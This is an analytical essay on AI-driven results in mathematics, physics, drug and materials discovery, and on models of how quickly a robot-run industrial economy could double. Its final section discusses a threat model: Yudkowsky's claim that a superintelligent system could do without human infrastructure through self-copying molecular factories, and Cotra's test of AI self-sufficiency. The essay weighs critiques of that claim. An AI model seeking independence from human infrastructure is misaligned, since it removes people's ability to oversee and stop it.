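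The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is similar. It concerns computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits while reading as few bits as possible. For some carefully structured strings, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials and showed that, if it was true, no such advantage could exist for most random strings. A startup called Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, proved the conjecture in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that the proof rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts already did not believe in. People had posed the question, predicted the answer and given the reason to care about it.

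The elliptic curve records are the clearest case of solving. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions that are fractions. Combining known solutions produces more of them, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the search technique to Noam Elkies's work in 2006. The searches left open the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit.

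### Results that others have built on

The best evidence that AI has opened up new work came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers took only one week to adapt the central technique and disprove another major conjecture. They were building on AI's work, though humans had still posed the questions.

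Machines have also started to build on machine results. One of the October papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and four more papers in the release cite the zeta function result. The machines did this before any human had worked through and understood the papers. A science that ran without people would have to work this way, with each result used to produce the next.

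Founding a new subject is different from solving problems that people have chosen. OpenAI drew up the list of 4,000 problems, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that by April 2026 some AI systems had proposed a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with minimal human help. But deciding that a whole new subject is worth studying is a much larger step than proposing one conjecture. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post in June that the models have no broader agendas. That may partly reflect how companies use them. A firm that wants to impress mathematicians has good reason to choose problems they already care about, and little reason to let a model spend a year on an unknown subject.

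### Thirty-two of the top hundred

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the most systematic attempt to measure the wave of AI results in mathematics. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Annualized, that rate is 16 times the previous record of four in a year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against the view that AI is mainly good at finding exceptions.

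The count has weaknesses, though they could not explain a sixteenfold jump. Mentions measure fame reasonably well, but they don't distinguish problems with memorable names from problems that many other theorems depend on. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, and some that people might soon have solved anyway. Aaronson writes that many colleagues had been closing in on one of the October results, which concerns the limits of simple quantum circuits. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

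The larger limitation is that the list includes only problems that were already famous. The count is therefore very good evidence about solving problems, but almost none about who will come up with the next hundred.

### Is solving problems the point?

Many mathematicians think it is a mistake to focus on how many problems AI has solved. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work because people could rarely solve a great problem without first understanding the subject much better. A model can now solve one with a correct but unreadable proof that doesn't provide that understanding, and the medallists think the companies' race to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

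*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) shows how an answer without an explanation can harm research. David Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. Nobody did, because his announcement had removed the reward for working it out. Hundreds of machine proofs could remove that reward across whole areas of research.

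Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton go further and describe the October release as industrial pollution. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), they argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. Human attention is limited, so a flood of unread papers makes the valuable ones harder to find.

Aaronson agrees that human understanding should stay at the centre, partly because people who understood the new ideas could put them to use. In a later version of *The Mathocalypse*, he admits he knows of no direct practical application for any of the results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly, by reducing a factor of log n to (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, the formula gives a saving of about one part in three trillion.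 But he dismisses the idea that companies should leave open problems alone, since anyone is free to try to solve them.

The medallists' objection is weaker when applied to machines running their own science than to mathematics as a human activity, because it assumes that people are the ones who need to understand. If AI systems can take an idea from one unreadable proof and use it in another, research can advance while human understanding falls behind. Aaronson also mentions that people could leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI. The papers that cite one another suggest that this has started on a small scale, but they come from one field and one developer, and people chose the problems.

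### Physics without experiments

Theoretical physics is a halfway case, because its calculations resemble mathematics but its theories are meant to describe the world. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for unpublished results that would each take a leading expert about a day to derive. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60% of these problems in September and that GPT-6 Astra soon solved nearly 90%. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, puts Astra's final score at 49 out of 50 and the cost at less than $3 per problem. The model also found hidden mistakes in several of the human solutions.

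These are set problems with definite answers, so they show that AI is good at solving problems it is given. The same article estimates that physics is 6 to 12 months behind mathematics, and finds no major physics discovery that the field credits to AI. Even the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof confirmed what physicists had long assumed. At least one researcher has used Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, the unfinished theory of how gravity works at the smallest scales. But no experiment can test this approach and no proof checker can verify it, so it is hard to know whether it is a breakthrough or a mistake.

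### New drugs and new viruses

In the laboratory, AI has made the most progress with molecules. Rentosertib, for example, is Insilico Medicine's drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's scientists chose the disease. Software then ranked possible targets in the body and picked an enzyme called TNIK, and a second program generated molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them before choosing one.

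*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average by the end of the trial, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the drug works.

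*A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar et al., 2025) describes a search for antibiotics unlike existing ones. The researchers used AI models to generate millions of candidate compounds, filtered the list and had 24 made. Seven killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one cleared much of a gonorrhoea infection, and another cleared much of a skin infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common drugs. The molecules were new, but people chose the bacteria, the filters and the tests.

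The most inventive design may be a set of viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues trained AI on DNA sequences and had it write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, using a small, well-studied virus as the template. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. One contained a packaging protein from a distant relative of the template, a swap that earlier researchers had tried and failed to engineer. This counts as inventing an object, although most of the parts had evolved naturally.

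AI can also choose the hypothesis. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, suggested drugs to try, and analysed the results of experiments that people carried out. After the first round, it suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which helped cells in a dish clear more debris. Nobody knew whether it would help a patient. Related drugs had already attracted interest as treatments for eye disease, so the suggestion was more a sensible connection than a new idea.

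### Materials and robot laboratories

Claims that AI has made new materials have been disputed before. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed, heated and X-rayed the powders. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The software had predicted crystals in which every element has its own fixed position, but in real crystals different elements often share positions. Many of the compounds reported as new were probably known materials of that kind.

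The same difficulty came up again in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a material with a certain resistance to compression, as they describe in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. Collaborators made one of the model's suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and its measured resistance was within 20% of the target. But Juelsholt (2025) argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the compound was a disordered material that chemists had described in 1972, and that it was in the model's training data. If so, the experiment confirmed that the model can solve the problem of finding a material with a useful property, but not that it can invent a new one.

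Robotic laboratories look more impressive when they have a clear number to improve. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up cells. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model designed experiments in batches, using the results of each to plan the next, and worked through more than 36,000 different mixtures. It cut the cost of the protein by 40% from the previous best method. People set the goal, prepared the chemicals and looked after the equipment. The work covered only one protein, which glows, so the robots could measure success with a light sensor.

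### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

Failed attempts do little harm in mathematics. OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but if the failures cost about as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost only between $400,000 and $4 million. A drug company with the same success rate would have to test ten useless molecules on patients in clinical trials for every good one. Slow experiments limit the pace of research in most sciences, and in drug development they also limit how often a machine can be wrong and still be useful.

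Checking a mathematical proof is also far more reliable than checking A-Lab's results. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof within seconds or hours, and a developer can use that result to discard bad answers and to train the next model. The A-Lab team used an X-ray pattern, which two groups of competent chemists interpreted in opposite ways. Training a model against a test like that may make it better at producing patterns that look right.

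Mathematicians also write down nearly everything a proof depends on, whereas a chemist's paper leaves out many details, such as how the powder looks when it has been ground enough or which supplier's solvent ruins the reaction. A model that has read every chemistry paper has still not learned these details, although robotic laboratories that record everything they do may gradually provide them.

So the best guide to where AI will advance next may be how quickly and cheaply researchers can tell a good answer from a bad one. The glowing protein, like a theorem, was easier to check than a new drug would be. Testing is slow and expensive in much of heavy industry, where a new alloy for a turbine blade has to withstand years of heat and stress before an engineer will trust it.

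## How fast could an automated industry grow?

An industry could grow very fast without any new science if machines could do all the work of building more machines. Growth is slow while people do that work. US manufacturing output rose 5% after inflation between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026). At that pace it would take about 42 years to double. Most estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy using today's technology fall between half a year and three years.

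### Why labour limits growth

Suppose a factory can make enough machine tools in two years to equip another factory like itself. Its owner could in principle double the number of factories every two years, but would soon run out of machinists. Hiring them away from other firms would leave those firms short, and raising and training a new machinist takes more than twenty years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, sees this as the main reason so little output goes into growth. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The Census Bureau's *2022 Annual Capital Expenditures Survey* found that US manufacturers spent $314 billion on buildings and equipment that year, about 12% of the value they added to the materials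 they bought. If they had spent several times as much, many of the new machines would have had no one to run them.

Robots would remove this limit because factories can make them. Binder assumes AGI exists but no other technology improves. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. An AI able to do all remote work could control them instead. Binder expects that humanoid robots would cost tens of thousands of dollars each if factories made as many of them as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. All this assumes robots could do every job in production, which is far from certain.

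### People, then robots, then very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers might wear cameras and get advice as they work, while the AI uses the footage to reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as well run. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, within a few years according to the paper's forum summary.

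Tenfold looks too high. A furnace can melt only so much steel a day, however good its crew is. Binder also gives a much lower figure for better management in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the technical series behind his article. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, which would raise the average plant's output by perhaps one-sixth. Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three compares the average with top firms, so it isn't directly comparable with Binder's figures, but it is much larger.

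In the second stage, robots replace the people and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar's preferred estimate of the speed compares the value of the equipment in US factories with the value those factories add each year. They give $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added for 2022, but both figures must be in trillions. Manufacturers could not have spent $314 billion on new capital in a year if all they owned was worth $5.4 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts manufacturing at about $3.2 trillion a year by mid-2026, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the bureau's capital figures, shows $2.8 trillion in 2022 for factories making nondurable goods alone. The slip does no harm, because only the ratio matters:

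5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

That is how long the factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment if they made nothing else. Construction time would lengthen this, as would wages, which the calculation ignores and which are roughly half the cost of making equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think running the factories day and night would more than make up for both. They add that superhuman management could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, and their final estimate is about a year or less.

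They also base an estimate on robots. A robot that worked three times the hours of a $40,000-a-year labourer, and twice as productively, would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it could pay for a copy of itself in five months. But for robots to double that fast, new factories would have to be built in weeks and pay for themselves in months, rather than the usual ten years. Allowing for this brings the estimated doubling time back to around a year. After all the adjustments, the appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

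Later doublings could be quicker, because goods tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which relates cost to the amount produced. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before cost halves:

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
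| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar think it is likely to take one to five doublings to halve the cost of robots. Suppose it takes three, the first doublings take a year each, and halving the cost also halves the time robots need to double. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and so on, as in Solomonoff's model of faster computers. This acceleration would break down too, since concrete has to set and ships have to cross oceans. Mines, power stations and factories would also have to get cheaper along with the robots, or they would slow the growth in robots.

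The third stage relies on very small machines, because small things are quicker to build. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies, which are complex enough to have brains, can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for self-copying machines. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated about five weeks for a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its normal size, since most industrial processes speed up as they shrink. But flies and rats can only make more of themselves, and they do so from food that other organisms have already assembled. This stage is still speculative, because nobody has designed a tiny machine that could copy itself from raw minerals and also build a turbine.

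### What every industry buys from every other

Dividing factories' capital by their output leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that the factories depend on, which would also have to double. Binder includes them by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

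The most recent detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests everything.

The calculation is easier to follow with two industries and invented figures. One industry makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials:

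| To produce one unit a year of | Machines worn out | Materials used | Machines in use as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year. That takes 30 units of materials, but making materials uses up a fifth of the output, so the economy has to produce 37.5 units (30 ÷ 0.8). The machine industry wears out 10 machines a year and the materials industry 3.75, which leaves 86.25 of the 100 new machines for expansion. The machine industry already has 80 machines in use and the materials industry 41.25, for a total of 121.25. The growth rate is therefore 86.25 ÷ 121.25, or about 71% a year.

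New machines start work at once and help to make the next ones, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in 0.97 years. If people use half the surplus for their own goods, such as cars and washing machines, growth falls to about 36% a year and doubling takes nearly two years.

Delays have a similar effect. If each machine takes six months to deliver and install, the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of six months ago. The growth rate g must then satisfy g × e^(g/2) = 0.71, which gives 54% a year and a doubling time of about 15 months. With a two-year delay, doubling takes almost two years even if people consume nothing.

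In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same for 398 of the industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The growth rates he gives correspond to these doubling times, in years, as he adds one complication after another:

| Added to the model | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
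| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Consumption affects the growth rate most. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people save. Binder gives a simpler case in his article, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

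Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Construction delays growth by less than the full building time because builders commit materials gradually, so on average each beam or motor sits idle for only about half that time. The table allows six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

The cost of robots and computing hardly affects the results as long as Binder's estimates are about right. He plays down the risk that they are wrong, saying that a tenfold increase in cost would not slow growth significantly, but his own figures show the doubling time rising from 0.9 to 1.5 years in the middle column. A tenfold error is quite possible, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of ten thousand.

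The result doesn't depend much on using American data. On a coarser set of tables, before counting the cost of robots, automated industry would double in 1.3 years in the United States, 1.8 in Germany and 1.0 in France. Binder found no reliable figures for China, but expects growth there to be somewhat faster because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

That last point explains one of the odder findings in the third part of the series, that older production methods are better for fast growth if robot labour is nearly free. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed much less machinery per ton of steel. Binder's central estimate falls to between four and eight months when each industry can choose between past and present methods and gets rid of the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only for human workers.

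The reliability of these estimates depends on how well the tables describe an economy that has never existed. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, but in Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today. The method assumes that a machinery industry many times larger would use the same mix of inputs as today's, and that there would be no shortage of inputs too specialised to have their own row in the tables.

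### The first few years

The yearly doublings could not start at once, because today's economy produces a lot of restaurant meals and office space but few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly the United States could shift to making such equipment if AGI arrived today and people kept consuming as much as they do now.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because there is so little of it initially. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the essential industries to grow because they are already large and power stations are expensive. At today's operating hours, their first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Running everything day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it again to about four. On the day-and-night schedule, the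 number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Many people might feel poorer for the first few years, because investors would outbid everyone else for construction workers, steel and machinery, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people while the boom lasted.

The model has an all-knowing planner who makes every investment in the best order, which real investors would not do. On the other hand, Binder points out that companies will probably have built a good deal of automated industry before AGI arrives. Four years is a reasonable guess for the first doubling if everything in the model is available and people want it to happen.

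### Would metals, fuel or chips run short?

Metals are a weaker limit on growth than they seem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could absorb much higher mining costs. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment per ton, growth in Binder's model would fall from 79% to 75% a year.

Copper is still a worry in the longer run. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. In an economy ten times the present size, miners would be digging ore containing about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming grains that a mill can separate, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though it requires thicker cables and bulkier motors. But growing to ten times the present size takes only a little over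 three doublings, and Binder says that his extrapolation probably breaks down at about that point.

Politics could also cause a shortage long before minerals ran out. Dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. The model treats each country as a closed economy that can make all its own inputs, so it leaves out export controls like those China imposed on rare earths in 2025.

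Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on electricity from solar panels and batteries, it would take about 1.5 years to double in the day-and-night case, or 1.4 with nuclear power, not counting delays and consumption. Binder says that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

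The solar estimate is optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed. With present technology, a solar panel also takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, and only then can it contribute to growth. When commenters on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* discussed whether this would cap the speed of growth, one replied that it limits only today's panels, because duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days. That is a good argument that physics allows faster growth, but achieving it would take a new kind of panel.

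Another reader thought the main bottleneck would be making the most advanced computer chips, which requires very specialised equipment with long waits. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and planners could allow for the waits by expanding chip production early. He admitted that he hadn't studied it in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. A chip bottleneck probably would be hidden, because the tables count ASML's lithography machines together with much simpler ones, and so can't show whether ASML could make ten times as many.

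MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months, already as fast as Binder's automated economy. This shows how quickly a complicated product can spread when buyers will pay very high prices for it. But the chip industry draws workers, electricity and money from an economy many times its size rather than reproducing itself, and it can do so only while it remains a small part of that economy.

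Computing could eventually grow only as fast as its power supply. In Binder's model, a server with eight AI processors draws about 12 kilowatts and costs $425,000, including its share of the building. A data centre that uses a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, would hold some 83,000 servers and cost around $35 billion. At the present pace, computing capacity would double eight more times in six years. Without more efficient chips, it would then need 256 times as much power, but the electricity industry would take about four years to double once, even with robots building it. More efficient chips would postpone this limit but not remove it.

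### Would people hold it back?

New technology usually takes decades to spread, but Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 anyway. He also expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than the car or the railway, because it could use existing tools and follow ordinary instructions.

Recent spending on American factories suggests that investment turns into production slowly. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026), annual spending on manufacturing buildings almost tripled from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion. Yet manufacturing output has grown by less than 2% a year since 2022. A building produces nothing until it has equipment and workers. Robots would reduce the need for workers, but a plant would still need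 equipment, a grid connection and months of adjustment before it ran well.

Regulation could slow growth much more, and a steelworks is harder to hide from regulators than software. Binder agrees that regulation would cause delays but thinks it would be very hard to stop the process everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could welcome them and collect the profits, and countries would have the same incentive.

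A simple calculation in his series supports this. Suppose investors start a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and the ordinary economy adds 13% of GDP to it each year, about what the United States now puts into buildings, equipment and housing. Total output doubles in about five years. If the ordinary economy puts in only 0.1% of GDP, output still doubles in about twelve years. A ban would therefore have to be almost complete to hold back growth for long. Even so, the delay could matter politically, because a country whose own rules set it back seven years might fall behind its rivals.

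Several readers asked where the money and the customers would come from. One feared that highly profitable investment in automation would push interest rates up sharply, leaving people who had lost well-paid jobs unable to refinance their debts. This could well happen, but it would hurt households more than it would slow the growth of automated industry, because a robot factory that can double its capital in a year or two can afford an interest rate that no homeowner could pay.

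In a fast-growing economy, most of the output goes to other factories, so nobody would have to buy a car every other day. But somebody would still have to want the factories. Binder argues that competition would motivate owners to keep building, since a company or country that consumed its surplus would soon fall behind one that reinvested it, including in weapons. Owners who felt secure might prefer to slow down and enjoy what they had.

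Binder's calculations can't predict what people would choose. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder gives strong reasons to think that today's equipment could copy itself in a year or two if labour were no obstacle, but weaker reasons to think that labour will stop being an obstacle or that people would let the process run.

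### Why many economists expect much less

Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in about two years and eight months. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Many economists expect AI to change this rate only slightly. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder criticises this widely cited estimate for, in effect, freezing AI at its 2023 abilities.

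Economic theory does not rule out explosive growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys models that allow for almost anything from slower growth to infinite output in a finite time. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* notes that common models predict accelerating growth once machines replace all labour, because a bigger economy also produces more new ideas. Epoch considers this strong but not conclusive evidence, since bottlenecks that the models leave out may also have kept growth down.

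Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a better-developed case for slow change in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that past growth in key US industries came mainly from better machines. On any given task, the productivity of machines has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers, so the economy gains each time a machine takes over a task from a person. But weak links limit the gain, as they do in research, so growth speeds up only gradually as machines take over the remaining tasks.

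Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose people spend a fifth of their income on manufactured goods and the rest on services such as teaching and nursing, and want to keep the two in the same proportion as they buy more. If goods became free, people could buy only 25% more of everything. A country might therefore produce ten times as many machines while its GDP rose modestly. Binder counts physical output because he is interested in power as well as living standards, and power depends on how much a country can build. Expensive services do little to limit the growth of physical output.

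The larger disagreement is about how much of the work machines will take over, and how soon. Jones and Tonetti study an economy in which automation advances task by task, while Binder starts from one in which it is complete or nearly so. He argues that a few leftover tasks would matter little, because all the people freed from other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. This argument holds for tasks that most people can learn in a few months, such as driving a crane, but it is weaker for tasks that very few people know how to do, such as polishing mirrors for a lithography machine.

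## Could machines run an economy without people?

An industry that doubled every year would still depend on people if it needed them to polish mirrors or repair power lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, thinks machines could end this dependence quickly. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any means of affecting the outside world could easily learn to do without human infrastructure. His example is a system that designs microscopic factories, which copy themselves using sunlight and air.

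Such factories would let machines bypass most of today's industry. Without them, machines would have to replace human workers in ordinary mines, power stations and chip plants, which would be slower and much harder to hide.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a strict test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI passes if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair and replace its power supply, buildings and chips, and find new materials when the old sources ran out. Ability alone is not enough, since an AI that could run a power station would still fail if people were running all the power stations when they died.

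### Building with single molecules

Molecular manufacturing means making things by placing molecules, or even single atoms, exactly where a design requires them. Ordinary chemistry mixes enormous numbers of molecules and lets them collide at random until the right ones react. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny arms, belts and gears that would assemble products piece by piece. One of his gears has about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as the protein that carries oxygen in blood. A factory made of such parts could build another factory, and by Drexler's deliberately cautious figures, the number of factories would double every hour.

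Living things are the best evidence that anything like this is possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and can double in number in less than a day. Each contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble almost any protein.

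Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes that are each useful. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up because it took a direct route in fish and evolution never rerouted it. Proteins mostly hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A designer who could plan ahead could use stronger materials, as aircraft builders do in place of feathers.

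Algae show that microscopic machines can copy themselves from simple ingredients, but they are much weaker evidence about what else such machines could make. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* likewise treats the rapid doubling of fruit flies as weak evidence about AI. No organism has grown a processor, and a self-sufficient AI would need processors or a substitute. Drexler did design a computer for his factories, made of sliding diamond rods, which he chose because they were easier to analyse than electronics.

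### What happened when people tried

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews how far this research had got. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build diamond-like structures with mechanical tools. It hoped to be assembling them in bulk by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030, but nearly all the work it produced was theoretical.

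One of its papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't simply grip and release things at that scale, so it has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and later break it. The atoms attach readily to the surface, but when the tool pulls away, tearing them off again takes less energy than leaving them behind. The tool failed in four out of five simulations with a germanium tip and in all of them with a silicon tip. In a later simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

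Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is so hard to image that his team could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guesses that, at the present rate of research, molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away, if it ever works.

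The blogger bhauth raises a more basic objection in *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023). At room temperature, molecules shake so violently that a tiny arm could not hold an atom steady. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, work despite this because they wrap around a molecule and change shape as it reacts. But a machine that used enzymes would also need something like a ribosome to make them, so it would end up as a living cell and would not need the arm. A dry machine's parts would stick together, and building diamond requires a vacuum that bhauth thinks a microscopic machine could not maintain.

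Readers had several answers. One was that each objection covers a change to only one feature of the design, when several changes together might avoid the problems. Another was that the tiny machines would not have to grow faster than bacteria. Engineered cells could do the fast, cheap copying, and drier machinery could make the few products that cells can't, such as computers. The second answer seems better because it uses cells for what they already do well, though somebody would still have to invent the drier machinery.

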